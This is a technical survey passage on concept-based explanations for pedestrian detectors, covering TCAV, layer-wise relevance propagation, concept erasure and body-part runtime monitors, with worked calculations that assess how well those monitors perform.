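Imperfect vectors can still carry information about a concept. When Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues moved activations in the direction of "dog", scores for dog breeds rose in about 70 per cent of cases, compared with about 50 per cent for most other classes. But in several late layers they found no clear effect on the dog classes. They attribute this to poorly aligned vectors, since concepts usually become easier to read in later layers. Choosing a layer by accuracy alone can therefore lead to the wrong one.

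### What to report with a concept result

A claim such as "the detector represents pedestrians with an IoU of 0.45" can't be judged without more detail. The report should identify the exact version of the detector and the layer, and give the scores of the other layers the engineers tried. It should also explain where the concept images and counterexamples came from and how the masks were made, and give the result of checking a sample by hand. Someone else could then repeat the analysis and check whether the concept vector measures pavement instead of pedestrians.

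Engineers should report a concept vector's score separately for near and distant people, and for original and swapped backgrounds. They should also state the number of training runs, with the average and worst results. Comparison with a control vector trained without the concept is particularly informative, because a score of 81 per cent is much less impressive if the control scores 74 per cent.

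An accurate mask on new images supports the claim that a layer contains information about where pedestrians are. To claim that the detector relies on this information to find them, engineers need a separate experiment in which they change the features and measure what happens to the predicted boxes.

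## Which concepts did a particular detection depend on?

To find out whether a detector used its information about legs to produce a particular box, an engineer can change the features slightly and measure how the box's score changes, divide the score among the features that produced it, or remove the information about legs and see whether the box disappears.

### The effect of a small step

For testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, express the effect of a small step along a concept vector as the sensitivity

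S = ∇h(z) · v

Here z contains a layer's activations for one image, h is the part of the network that computes the class score from z, and v is the concept vector, scaled to length 1. The gradient ∇h(z) lists how quickly the score changes with each feature. Suppose the score for "person" rises by 2 for each unit of the first feature and falls by 1 for each unit of the second. If "head" has the vector (0.8, 0.6), the sensitivity is 2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.6 = 1.0. Moving z by 0.1 in the "head" direction then raises the score by about 0.1.

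Kim and colleagues typically train a vector for each concept 500 times, with different random counterexamples, to guard against meaningless vectors. They accept a concept only if the resulting TCAV scores for the class differ significantly from 0.5. A single detection has no class score, but an engineer can check whether S has the same sign for all of these vectors.

The sign of a concept's measured effect can be stable and still be wrong. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) describes a test on bird images for which the true effect of each body part was known. In one example, a vector trained as a linear classifier gave wings a negative effect on the class, while a pattern-based vector gave the correct, positive sign.

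Small steps can also mislead because networks aren't linear. Assume a detector calculates

score = 4 × min(head, 1) + body

A pedestrian with head = 2 and body = 1 scores 5. The sensitivity to "head" is zero because further evidence of a head adds nothing, but without the head feature the score would fall to 1. Another pedestrian, whose head is hidden, has head = 0 and body = 3, and scores 3. The sensitivity to "head" is now 4, although the head feature contributed nothing to the score.

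*Best of both worlds* (2021) also notes that a high sensitivity doesn't quantify the concept's role in the decision. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) replaces the derivative with a step of fixed size. For the second pedestrian, a step of 2 raises the score by 4, while the derivative predicts a rise of 8. The fixed step is more accurate, but it still measures the effect of adding a head.

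### Choosing one box

The engineer first has to trace a detection back to the candidate that survived non-maximum suppression and choose one of its numbers, usually the class score. In CSP, this would be the score of the cell at the person's centre.

The concept vector needs adapting too. Kim and colleagues give it a separate weight for every feature in every cell, and *Explaining Explainability* shows that such vectors can depend on a concept's position in the image. Pedestrians can appear anywhere, so one weight per feature, shared across all cells, is more suitable. The engineer can then calculate ∇h · v in each cell and add up the results. If three cells give 0.5, 0.3 and −0.1, the box's sensitivity is 0.7. The separate values also show whether the effect comes from the detected person's head or a neighbour's.

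TCAV research still concentrates on classifiers. *E-TCAV* (2026), a recent version, defines the method for class scores only.

### Relevance propagation step by step

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the score of the chosen box and divides it among the features of the last layer. It then divides each feature's share among the features of the layer before, and continues back to the pixels. The basic rule is

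R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / z_j) · R_j

where z_ij is the contribution of feature i to feature j in the next layer, z_j is the sum of all contributions to j, and R_j is the relevance that j has already received.

Suppose a score of 5 consists of 3 from feature A and 2 from feature B. In the layer before, "head" contributed 2 to A and "pavement" contributed 1, so "head" receives two thirds of A's relevance, which is 2, and "pavement" receives the remaining 1. Both contributed equally to B, so each receives 1 more. "Head" then has a total relevance of 3 and "pavement" has 2, which add up to the original score of 5.

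The rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If they are +10 and −9, their sum is 1, so the rule splits a relevance of 1 into +10 and −9. Several variants deal with this. The ε rule only adds a small number to the denominator. The γ rule gives extra weight to positive contributions, which produces +3.6 and −2.6 at the usual setting of 0.25. The z⁺ rule ignores negative contributions, which gives 1 and 0. The heatmaps become less noisy from one variant to the next, but they also lose evidence against the detection.

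### One filter at a time

Concept relevance propagation treats each filter in a layer as a concept. A filter's relevance for a box is the sum of its relevance over all cells. To find which parts of the image contributed through this filter, the method propagates only this filter's relevance back to the pixels. An engineer then names the filter by looking at the images in which it was most relevant.

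*Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2022) adapts the method to detectors and to segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel. For a detector, the explanation starts from the class score of one box, with all other outputs set to zero. For segmentation, it starts from all pixels of the chosen class. The paper uses YOLOv5 and YOLOv6 trained on COCO, a UNet trained on Cityscapes street scenes, and DeepLabV3+ trained on PASCAL VOC.

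They tested the relevance values on 100 random predictions. In "concept flipping", they set the most relevant filters of a layer to zero, one after another, and recorded how far the score fell. "Concept insertion" started with all filters at zero and restored the most relevant ones first. The table gives the results for the two detectors, and higher values mean a larger effect. The last column gives the share of YOLOv6 filters that together account for 80 per cent of the total, so lower is better there.

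| Filters ranked by | Flipping, YOLOv5 | Flipping, YOLOv6 | Insertion, YOLOv5 | Insertion, YOLOv6 | Filters for 80%, YOLOv6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance, ε rule | 2.39 | 1.45 | 2.78 | 1.37 | 22.5% |
| Relevance, γ rule | 2.02 | 1.34 | 2.60 | 1.72 | 17.8% |
| Relevance, z⁺ rule | 1.85 | 1.20 | 2.46 | 1.65 | 21.9% |
| Gradient | 1.81 | 1.09 | 2.38 | 1.19 | 27.3% |
| Average activation | 1.43 | 1.00 | 2.09 | 1.35 | 49.2% |

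Strong activation is a poor guide to which filters a detection depended on, because a filter may be responding to another object in the image. Relevance is a better guide in nearly every comparison, but the explanations still include many filters. If an explanation includes 17.8 per cent of the filters in a 512-filter layer, there are 91 to inspect.

The flipping test may also favour relevance propagation (LRP). *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) points out that LRP implicitly compares each feature with zero, which is also the value the test inserts.

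### Dogs, surfboards and other context

Heatmaps for single filters make it possible to measure how much a detection draws on its surroundings. Dreyer and colleagues define

context score = positive relevance outside the box / total positive relevance

and average it over several detections. If a filter has a positive relevance of 10 and 7 of it lies outside the box, its context score is 0.7. To check the scores, they replaced the backgrounds of 60 random detections with noise, grey or random colours and measured how much each filter's relevance changed. The correlation with the context scores was 0.80 for YOLOv5 and 0.71 for YOLOv6.

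For the class "person", YOLOv6 had filters that responded to kites, horses, beaches and surfboards in splashing water. For "frisbee", it had filters that responded to dogs. When Dreyer and colleagues painted the dog out of one photograph, the detector missed the frisbee. Setting the dog filters to zero lowered the frisbee score by about 6 per cent in images with dogs and had no significant effect in images without them. Dog filters are probably almost inactive when there is no dog, so setting them to zero would change little in those images whether or not the detector relied on dogs to find frisbees. The painted-out dog is more direct evidence, but it is only one example.

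Dreyer and colleagues also found photographs in which setting three of a layer's 512 filters to zero made YOLOv6 miss a surfboard, although these filters responded to people. Removing surfboard filters affected the detection of people less. They attribute the difference to the training data, in which 97 per cent of surfboards appear with a person but only 5 per cent of people appear with a surfboard.

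By the same reasoning, a detector trained only on street scenes could depend more on context than these COCO detectors do, because nearly all the pedestrians in its training images would be near a road or pavement, much as nearly all the surfboards were near a person. The experiments on "person" did not test such a detector.

### Relevance along a concept vector

A single filter seldom corresponds exactly to "leg" or "wheel". Motzkus, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024), in *Locally Testing Model Detections for Semantic Global Concepts*, therefore combine relevance propagation with ordinary concept vectors. Their method propagates the relevance of a detection back to the layer with the concept vector, keeps only the part in the vector's direction, and continues to the pixels. For a vector v of length 1, projecting the relevance R onto it gives

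R_concept = (R · v) v

If a cell has relevance (3, 1) and the vector for "leg" is (0.8, 0.6), then R · v is 3 and the projected relevance is (2.4, 1.8). This changes the total from 4 to 4.2, so the relevance no longer adds up to the score of the box. With the vector (1, 0), the projected relevance is (3, 0), which is the same as selecting the first filter.

An engineer can start the analysis from a single detection, several selected objects, or all positive outputs before non-maximum suppression. The last option shows whether the network used a concept anywhere in the image.

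Motzkus and colleagues tested SSD and Faster R-CNN, both trained on COCO, with vectors for Broden concepts such as "eye", "ear", "plant" and "wheel". Detection scores fell faster when they deleted pixels in the order given by the vectors' heatmaps than when they deleted pixels at random. The pattern-based vectors did especially well on this test, but their heatmaps also covered other parts of the object and the background. A faster fall can therefore mean only that a heatmap marks pixels that are important to the detection, whether or not they belong to the concept.

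The vectors also represented narrower concepts than their names suggest. The "wheel" vector worked best for wheels of a certain size and orientation on a certain type of vehicle, so it might fit the wheels of a bicycle seen from the side but not those of an office chair. Similarly, low relevance along the "leg" vector could mean either that the detector ignored a pedestrian's legs or that the vector doesn't fit legs seen from that angle.

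Motzkus and colleagues then used vectors for "surfboard", "stop sign" and "skis" to examine individual detections of people. The heatmaps showed positive relevance on these objects, which they take as evidence that the detector used them. They present these cases as examples and don't measure how often this happens or whether the detector still finds the person when the object is removed.

### Typical and unusual detections

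Relevance values can also show whether a detection resembles earlier ones. *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* describes each detection by a list of relevance values, one per filter, and groups the lists from the training images. The centre of each group is a prototype, a typical combination of concepts. A new detection far from its nearest prototype counts as an outlier.

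The experiment used a YOLOv6 detector trained on 435 drone images of a flood. It could detect cars and people, but the evaluation covered only cars because the detector performed better on them. Its four prototypes corresponded to white cars, dark cars, red ambulances and blurry cars. In one image, the detector wrongly detected a roof window as a white car. The method flagged this as an outlier because the filter for the side windows of white vehicles had far more relevance in this detection than in the nearest prototype.

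For pedestrians, the same comparison might reveal that a detector has mistaken a lamp post for a person. However, one correct warning doesn't show how many false detections the method would flag, or how many real people in unusual poses it would also flag.

The paper repeated the insertion and deletion tests on 100 validation samples. The ε rule and two gradient methods gave the best rankings, while activations were only slightly better than a random order. The poor result for activations matches what Dreyer and colleagues found, but the tests again set whole filters to zero.

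For flood segmentation, the same approach produced ten prototypes, including long, narrow floods and flooded streets.

### Minimal sets of concepts

Removing one concept at a time can miss a detector's dependence on concepts that can replace each other. Suppose a detector calculates 2 × head + 2 × legs + pavement, where each concept is 1 if present and 0 if not, and reports a person if the result is at least 2. With all three present, removing any one leaves a result of at least 3, so none of them seems necessary.

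In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) search for sets of concepts instead. An abductive explanation is a minimal set that preserves the output when all other concepts are erased, where "minimal" means that no smaller part of the set would suffice. In the example, {head} and {legs} each qualify. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set whose erasure changes the output. In the example, that set is {head, legs}.

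With 300 concepts, the number of possible sets has 91 digits, so the search needs shortcuts. The main shortcut is to assume that restoring a concept never switches the network from its original answer to a different one. This assumption could fail for pedestrians if, for example, a concept associated with advertising posters makes the network less likely to detect a real person.

Erasing a concept from the features is not straightforward either. Canizales and colleagues compared three methods:

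- Orthogonal erasure changes the features so that they have no component along the erased concept, while their components along the other concept vectors stay the same.
- SPLiCE rebuilds the features from a small number of concept vectors and leaves out the erased ones.
- LEACE learns a transformation after which no linear classifier can detect the concept.

The choice of erasure method had a large effect on the number of contrastive sets found. For cars that a ResNet18 classifier recognised correctly, one search procedure found an average of 1,602 sets per image with orthogonal erasure, 167 with LEACE and 56 with SPLiCE. With the VGG19 classifier, rebuilding the features with SPLiCE often changed the prediction before anything had been erased, so Canizales and colleagues dropped SPLiCE for that model.

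Ten or fewer sets of concepts were enough to explain every image in most of the groups examined, such as all correctly recognised cars. But the concept vectors came from CLIP and were only approximately translated for the other classifiers. Some explanations also make little sense. For satellite images of annual crops, "fairy" and "coal" were among the most widely applicable explanations.

The experiments tested only classifiers, on images of animals, objects and landscapes. For a detector, an engineer would also have to decide what counts as the same output, since erasing a concept could leave the score unchanged but shift the bounding box enough to turn the detection into a miss.

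### When removal misleads

If a box disappears after an engineer removes "head", the detector may have needed the head, or the altered features may be unlike anything it met in training. Assume a head feature is 6 on heads and 4 everywhere else, and the detector calculates

score = head − 4 + body

and reports a person if the score is above 0. A pedestrian with head = 6 and body = 3 scores 5. Replacing the 6 with 4, the value for a cell without a head, leaves a score of 3 and the box remains. Setting the feature to zero gives −1 and the box disappears, although no real image would produce a zero there. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) calls the loss of information "deletion" and the misleading effect of the inserted value "spoofing". In this example, deletion costs 2 points and spoofing another 4.

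Masking pixels has the same problem. *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (2023) gives the example of a classifier for cows and camels. Covering the sky with a single colour may drastically change the prediction even though the sky was unimportant.

No replacement value suits every network. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), a study of language models, favors average activations or activations from another input because they keep the network closer to its normal state. But in the small image classifiers tested in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), setting filters to zero did less damage than setting them to their average. This is probably because many filters output zero when their feature is absent, so using the average makes the feature seem weakly present everywhere.

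Retraining the network without the feature would avoid the unfamiliar input. Hooker and colleagues, quoted in *BASED-XAI* (2022), argue that the cause of a drop remains unclear without retraining. But retraining produces a different network, and a manufacturer needs to know what its own detector depends on. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) instead recommends realistic replacements from a generative model, though this requires verifying that model as well.

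An engineer can narrow down the cause with controls. One control passes the features through the erasure method without erasing anything, and another removes a random direction that changes the features equally. The detection should remain in both cases. If it does, but disappears when the engineer replaces the head component with features from similar people whose heads are hidden, dependence on the head is the most plausible explanation. If the detection remains after this replacement, the detector may still use the head, because the legs may be sufficient on their own or the vector may capture only part of what the layer represents.

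### Explaining a missed pedestrian

The detectors missed the frisbees and surfboards because researchers had deliberately changed the images or features. None of these experiments explained why a detector missed a pedestrian in an unaltered street scene.

On a labelled test image, an engineer can take the candidate box closest to the person, as *DExT* does, and first check which of the causes described by Miller and colleagues applies.

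If the score was too low, relevance propagation can divide it into contributions, but the choice of rule is critical. A confidence of 0.3 corresponds to a score of −0.85 before the sigmoid function. That score could be the sum of +0.5 and −1.35, if the detector found little evidence of a person, or of +4 and −4.85, if it found strong evidence but something else outweighed it. The z⁺ rule discards negative contributions, so it hides the difference between these two cases.

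TCAV sensitivity can show which concept would raise the score. A high value for "leg" means that more evidence of legs would have raised it, but not that hidden legs caused the miss. Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that miss rates rose for people with hidden lower bodies, but this doesn't show why a particular person was missed, since that person may also have been far away or badly lit.

A stronger test would transfer the "leg" component from a similar pedestrian whom the detector found to the missed pedestrian. If the box then appears, but doesn't appear when a random component of the same size is transferred, the added leg information was enough to correct the miss. Other changes, such as a clearer head or a different background, might also have been enough.

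## Can a check on body parts reveal missed pedestrians?

In 2022, Schwalbe and colleagues proposed a runtime monitor that warns of missed pedestrians by looking for body parts where the detector returns no person. It measures how badly each pixel breaks the rule "a body part belongs to a person" and raises an alarm if the violation is large enough.

### From two masks to an alarm

Schwalbe and colleagues attached concept models for eyes, arms, wrists, legs and ankles to the detector. Each model is a weighted sum of the kind described earlier and gives every pixel a confidence between 0 and 1. The researchers also turned the detector's person boxes into a mask, where each pixel inside a box gets that box's score and all other pixels get 0.

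Ordinary logic accepts only true and false, so the monitor would have to convert both masks to true or false at a threshold such as 0.5. A leg with a confidence of 0.49 would then be treated the same as one with 0.01. Fuzzy logic avoids this by calculating with truth values between 0 and 1. Its versions give the same results when all values are 0 or 1 but differ in between. The table shows the three that Schwalbe and colleagues considered, where a and b are the truth values of two statements. The last two columns apply the rule to a pixel with 0.8 for "body part" and 0.3 for "person".

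| Logic | a or b | a implies b | Truth of the rule | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Łukasiewicz | min(1, a + b) | min(1, 1 − a + b) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gödel | max(a, b) | max(1 − a, b) | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Product | a + b − ab | 1 − a + ab | 0.44 | 0.56 |

The alarm is one minus the truth of the rule. In product logic this equals a × (1 − b), where a is the body-part confidence and b is the person confidence. Here it is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. If the two confidences were independent probabilities, the alarm would be the probability of a body part without a person. Ordinary logic, with both confidences thresholded at 0.5, would give the maximum alarm of 1. The three fuzzy versions of "implies" can differ only where a box with a score below 1 covers the pixel. Without a box, b is 0 and all three give an alarm of 0.8.

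The "or" operation merges the masks for the five body parts into one. A pixel with 0.6 for "leg" and 0.5 for "ankle" gets 0.8 for "body part" in product logic, 0.6 in Gödel logic and 1 in Łukasiewicz logic.

Another definition of "implies" in fuzzy logic, from product logic, sets the truth to b / a whenever b is smaller than a. A background pixel with 0.02 for "body part" and 0.01 for "person" would then have an alarm of 0.5, compared with 0.02 under the definition in the table. Schwalbe and colleagues rejected the product-logic definition because it produced many false alarms.

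To get one alarm for the whole image, the monitor averages the pixel alarms in every window of 33 by 33 pixels and takes the highest average. A single faulty pixel has almost no effect on this value, because each window contains 1,089 pixels. Concept masks come from a coarse grid, so the mask for an arm can extend past the person's box even when the box is correct. Averaging also reduces the effect of these errors.

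The pixel alarms show where the suspected error is, so a vehicle could ignore an alarm far from its path. According to Schwalbe's dissertation, an alarm could also lower the system's confidence in the detector's output or make the system compute that output another way.

### Calibrating the concept models

Calculating with confidences makes sense only if they are realistic. A concept model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80 per cent of the pixels it scores 0.8 for "leg" show a leg. The Dice loss worked well for locating body parts but is a poor choice here, because a mask can have a good outline even if its confidences are much too high.

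Schwalbe and colleagues measured this by grouping pixels by confidence and comparing each group's confidence with how often it was right. For Mask R-CNN, the gap in the worst group averaged 0.62 with the Dice loss and 0.88 with the loss from Net2Vec, but only 0.15 with ordinary cross-entropy, so they used cross-entropy for the monitor. At the usual threshold of 0.5, this lowered the average set IoU of the five body parts from 0.26 to 0.24. With the best threshold for each part, cross-entropy scored higher, at 0.30 compared with 0.27.

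They then applied a Laplace approximation, which replaces the single list of weights in a concept model with a range of plausible lists and averages their confidences. If two equally plausible lists give a cell the scores 1 and 5, their confidences are 0.73 and 0.99, which average 0.86. A single list with the middle score of 3 would give 0.95, so averaging makes the concept model's confidences less extreme where its weights are uncertain. The method takes little computation because a concept model has few weights. But cross-entropy had already solved most of the problem, and the worst gap only fell from 0.146 to 0.140.

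### How well the alarm found errors

The test used Mask R-CNN, EfficientDet-D1 and 2,693 photographs from COCO. A pixel counted as missed if it lay inside a labelled person's box but had a value below 0.5 in the detector's person mask. An image counted as faulty if at least half the pixels in any 33-by-33 window were missed.

This definition differs from a count of missed pedestrians. An image can be faulty even though the detector found the person, if the box it drew is much too small. The test also ignores many of the distant people whom detectors miss most often, because a person with the CityPersons proportions who is less than about 40 pixels tall can't fill half a window.

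The table gives the range across ordinary, Łukasiewicz and product logic, with and without calibration, except in the two rows that name a version.

| Measure | Mask R-CNN | EfficientDet-D1 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC for pixels | 0.829–0.834 | 0.840–0.847 |
| AUC for images | 0.619–0.632 | 0.671–0.696 |
| F1 for images, best threshold | 0.455–0.466 | 0.749–0.755 |
| F1 at threshold 0.5, ordinary logic | 0.146 | 0.421 |
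| F1 at threshold 0.5, calibrated Łukasiewicz logic | 0.295 | 0.592 |
| F10 for images, best threshold | 0.975 | 0.993 |

AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty case gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen sound one. Guessing gives 0.5. The values for pixels are high partly because most pixels show background far from any person and are easy to judge. Whole images are harder to judge because one misplaced concept mask anywhere can cause a false alarm. With Mask R-CNN, the faulty image gets a higher alarm score than the sound one in only about 63 per cent of pairs.

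Fuzzy logic helped most when the alarm threshold stayed at its default of 0.5. When Schwalbe and colleagues chose the best threshold instead, the advantage over ordinary logic nearly disappeared. An engineer who can tune the threshold on labelled images therefore gains little from fuzzy logic.

### Comparison with an alarm that always fires

Schwalbe and colleagues conclude that a single rule can uncover a substantial share of a detector's errors. For EfficientDet, they report that the monitor finds at least 98 per cent of the faulty images (recall) and that at least 60 per cent of its alarms are correct (precision). The monitor is useful only if its precision is higher than the share of images that are faulty, because an alarm that fires for every image would find all the faulty ones with a precision equal to that share.

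The paper doesn't make this comparison, so the following figures come from a separate calculation with its published scores. The F10 score combines precision P and recall R but gives recall far more weight:

F10 = 101 · P · R / (100 · P + R)

The paper reports that 27.7 per cent of images were faulty but doesn't say for which detector. At this share, an alarm that always fires has a precision of 0.277 and a recall of 1, so its F10 is 27.98 / 28.7 = 0.975. The Mask R-CNN monitor's best score is the same, so by this measure checking body parts was no better than always raising the alarm.

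EfficientDet's monitor scored 0.993. An alarm that always fires would get the same score, after rounding, if 57 to 60 per cent of the images were faulty. The true share can't be higher, because the best threshold would then have scored more than 0.993, but it could be lower if the monitor did better than the constant alarm.

However, the share can't be as low as 27.7 per cent. At that share, an F10 of 0.993 would require an AUC of at least 0.70, but the highest published value is 0.696. There are also good reasons to expect a higher share. EfficientDet's boxes fit the labelled people less well than Mask R-CNN's, and its input images are 640 pixels square instead of 400, so the same missed person covers more of a 33-pixel window.

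The F1 scores, which weight precision and recall equally, fit this explanation. The monitor's best F1 was 0.755, compared with 0.73 for an alarm that always fires, since 58 per cent of the images were faulty.

At that share, about 1,570 of the 2,693 images are faulty. With a recall of 0.98 and a precision of 0.60, the monitor raises an alarm for about 95 per cent of all images. This is hardly better than an alarm that always fires, because the monitor avoids only roughly 90 of 1,120 false alarms and misses about 30 faulty images.

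The monitor's alarms are more reliable with a stricter threshold. Schwalbe and colleagues report a precision of at least 0.95 at a recall of at least 0.1 for EfficientDet, or about 157 faulty images found with eight false alarms. Random alarms would be right 58 per cent of the time. The body parts therefore contain information about the detector's errors, but at this precision the monitor finds only about one faulty image in ten.

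The rule is worse at finding errors by Mask R-CNN, the better detector, which also makes fewer of them. Even the strict setting is weak. The rule's best F0.1 score, which gives precision far more weight than recall, is 0.492, so precision can't exceed about 0.51 at a recall of 0.1 or more. At most about half the alarms would be right, compared with 28 per cent if alarms were raised at random.

### Alarms when errors are rare

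The precision measured on these photographs wouldn't carry over to a vehicle. It depends on the share of images with an error, s, on the recall r, and on the share f of sound images that cause an alarm:

precision = r · s / (r · s + f · (1 − s))

In the strict setting for EfficientDet, r is 0.1 and f is about 0.0074, or eight of 1,120 images. If only one camera image in a hundred contained an error, precision would fall from 0.95 to 0.12. At ten images per second, the monitor would raise about four false alarms a minute, and they would probably come in bursts because successive images are similar. Needless braking at that rate would be unacceptable, though a milder reaction such as checking another sensor might be possible.

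Schwalbe and colleagues had the same problem when they reversed the rule to "a person has a body part". This rule should reveal false positives, because a box around a lamp post contains no arms or legs. They counted a box as false if it scored above 0.5 and labelled boxes covered less than 20 per cent of its area. By this definition, 1.60 per cent of Mask R-CNN's boxes were false, and only 0.03 per cent of EfficientDet's.

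With calibrated product logic, the reversed rule had an AUC of 0.930 for Mask R-CNN and 0.985 for EfficientDet, but the best F1 scores were only 0.25 and 0.08. The rarity of errors lowers precision but doesn't affect AUC. Among 10,000 EfficientDet boxes, three would be false. Even a monitor that flagged all three and only 1 per cent of the correct boxes would raise about 100 false alarms, giving it a precision of 0.03 and an F1 of about 0.06.

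The list of body parts adds to the false alarms because it doesn't include the torso. If only a person's coat is visible between two parked cars, the network can correctly detect the person even though the check recognises no body part.

### Finding typical errors and comparing detectors

False alarms matter less when an engineer uses the rule to choose images for inspection, because only the worst cases need attention. Schwalbe and colleagues looked at the images with the lowest scores for the original rule, after excluding pixels with almost no alarm. In some of these images, Mask R-CNN drew boxes that were too small for people whom an object had visually cut in two. It also seemed to confuse the features of people with those of animals and puppets. EfficientDet missed people whose faces were only slightly hidden, for example by an object or the edge of the image.

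These observations suggest specific remedies, such as adding training images in which an object in front of a person splits the visible body into two parts. The inspection doesn't show how common each type of error is.

The rule's average truth over all images can also be used to compare detectors. With calibrated product logic, it was 0.991 for Mask R-CNN and 0.977 for EfficientDet. Both values are close to 1 because the rule is automatically true wherever there is no body part. This weakens the comparison, because a detector whose layers contained no information about limbs would produce empty concept masks and could get a perfect score.

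For the same reason, the monitor can't catch every missed pedestrian. It finds body parts in the detector's own activation maps, so it can flag a person whose legs appear in those maps but for whom the detector produced no box. If fog hides the person so well that the early layers don't respond, the monitor finds no legs and raises no alarm. The concept models can also introduce errors. The background tests by Schwalbe and colleagues suggest that a concept vector may respond partly to the surroundings, in which case an empty pavement could cause an alarm.

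### A plausibility check with a separate network

In *Interpretable Model-Agnostic Plausibility Verification for 2D Object Detectors*, Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023) checked each of the detector's boxes with a separate network, which doesn't depend on the detector's activation maps. In a paper on his doctoral project, Keser (2023) defined plausibility as the degree to which a network's outputs agree with established knowledge or expected behaviour.

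The check cuts the box out of the image and passes it to a concept bottleneck model, a classifier that must base its decision on named concepts. The first part of the model estimates whether the cutout contains each of ten objects: a head, arm, torso, leg, hand, wheel, window, headlight, door and licence plate. A small second part uses only these ten values to choose a class. If the detector returned "person" and the check chooses another class, it raises an alarm, and an engineer can look at the ten values to find out why.

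Keser and colleagues added a filter that turns each picture into an edge image, largely independent of colour and lighting, before the model processes it. On pictures from Broden, the model's accuracy was 90 to 93 per cent for recognising the five human body parts and 87.4 per cent for classifying people. Accuracy in classifying people fell only to 84.7 per cent with artificial fog, but to 65.4 per cent with snow.

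Without the filter, the accuracy for people dropped from 89.3 per cent to between 33 and 36 per cent under all nine kinds of image damage, including a simple change in brightness. This uniform drop may indicate a more general problem with the unfiltered model, so the comparison may exaggerate the filter's benefit.

The results for actual detectors depended heavily on further training:

| Detector and images | Further training on its errors | Precision for false pedestrian boxes | Recall |
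|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, COCO | No | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| SqueezeDet, KITTI | No | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| SqueezeDet, KITTI | Yes | 0.72 | 0.95 |

Without further training, the check missed nearly all false boxes. Keser and colleagues inspected more than 50 boxes that overlapped no labelled object of their class and had caused no alarm. They attributed most of these to missing, inaccurate or inconsistent labels, so the check's true recall on COCO may be higher than measured.

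For the last row of the table, Keser and colleagues marked SqueezeDet's boxes in 3,731 training images as right or wrong and continued training the check on them. This improved the recall greatly, but the check then reflected the errors of one detector, so a manufacturer might have to repeat the training after every update to the detector. They don't report what share of the pedestrian boxes was wrong, so the precision of 0.72 can't be compared with that of an alarm that always fires.

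The ten concept values may also be less informative than their names suggest. Keser and colleagues trained both parts of the model together. *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) warns that concept values trained this way can contain information about the class that is unrelated to the named concept. A high value for "leg" might then mean only that the picture resembles a person.

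*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) studies bird classifiers and tests whether a concept's value depends on the relevant part of the image by covering that part. If an engineer covers a pedestrian's legs and the value for "leg" stays high, the model must have inferred it from something else.

The check examines only boxes that the detector has returned, so it can't find a pedestrian who has no box. Keser and colleagues leave such errors to future work.

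### Monitors since 2025

Newer monitors can warn of missed objects, but the main examples don't use body parts. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, also use fuzzy rules, but theirs describe driving conditions. The monitor learns typical combinations of weather, place, time of day and image contrast, along with whether the detector was reliable in each. An example is a clear day on a city street with a contrast of 0.67. How well a new situation o fits a typical one p is

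membership = 1 / (1 + ‖o − p‖² / σ²)

where σ is the spread of the group. A situation at a distance of σ from the typical one has a membership of 0.5.

An engineer can read these rules and use them to decide where a vehicle may drive. The monitor also needs no access to the detector's activation maps. It can warn that a detector is unreliable on rainy nights, but it can't point to a leg that has no bounding box around it. The case study was about failures to detect vehicles ahead.

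*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) tries to detect when YOLOv8 has missed someone by comparing its internal features with those of DINO, a general-purpose image network. A small network converts each set of features into a vector of 64 numbers. During training, it learns to make the two vectors similar if YOLOv8 found everyone in the image and dissimilar if it missed someone. Unrelated vectors in so many dimensions are usually almost at right angles, so an unfamiliar image should cause an alarm by default.

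The test again used the 2,693 COCO validation images that contain people. YOLOv8 found 64.3 per cent of the people in all these images, and 84.5 per cent of those in the images that the monitor accepted at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. With four other monitors based on YOLOv8's or DINO's features, YOLOv8 found 65.1 to 69.1 per cent of the people in the accepted images.

This is a clear improvement, though the detector still missed more than 15 per cent of the people in images that the monitor classified as safe. Some of the gain may come from rejecting crowded images. Such images are more likely to contain a missed person, and rejecting them removes many missed people at once. Comparing this monitor with one that only counts people would show how large this effect is.

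The check on body parts did slightly better than a method that measures the distance to the nearest training images when both were tested on drawings, paintings, bad-weather images and other unfamiliar material. The detector found an average of 34.2 per cent of the people in images the check accepted, compared with 32.8 per cent in images the distance method accepted.

Unlike the 2022 monitor, this one gives a single score for the whole image, so it doesn't show where the missed person might be or which body part suggests that someone is there. Its advantage is that DINO's features can contain information that the detector's own layers have lost.

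A monitor could also use several images in a row, as Schwalbe and colleagues suggested for future work. *TRIM* (2026) does this for detectors that use LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances. It summarises the detector's activations in each scan and looks for patterns over time that indicate a missed object. On nuScenes, a dataset of driving scenes, it worked better than an otherwise identical monitor that used one scan at a time. A camera monitor based on body parts could similarly wait until a leg has appeared without a box in several successive images, which should reduce false alarms but would delay the warning.

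## Can a detector be built to recognise people by their body parts?

A monitor that looks for body parts in a detector's layers depends on the information that ordinary training happens to leave there. Feifel instead builds a comparison with meaningful vectors into the detector. In his first design, the prototype-based detector, four learned vectors decide whether a pedestrian is present, but nobody can tell what each one stands for. In his second, the concept-based detector, the vectors stand for head, torso, arm and leg, but the bounding boxes come from a separate branch that doesn't use them.

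### Comparing each cell with four prototypes

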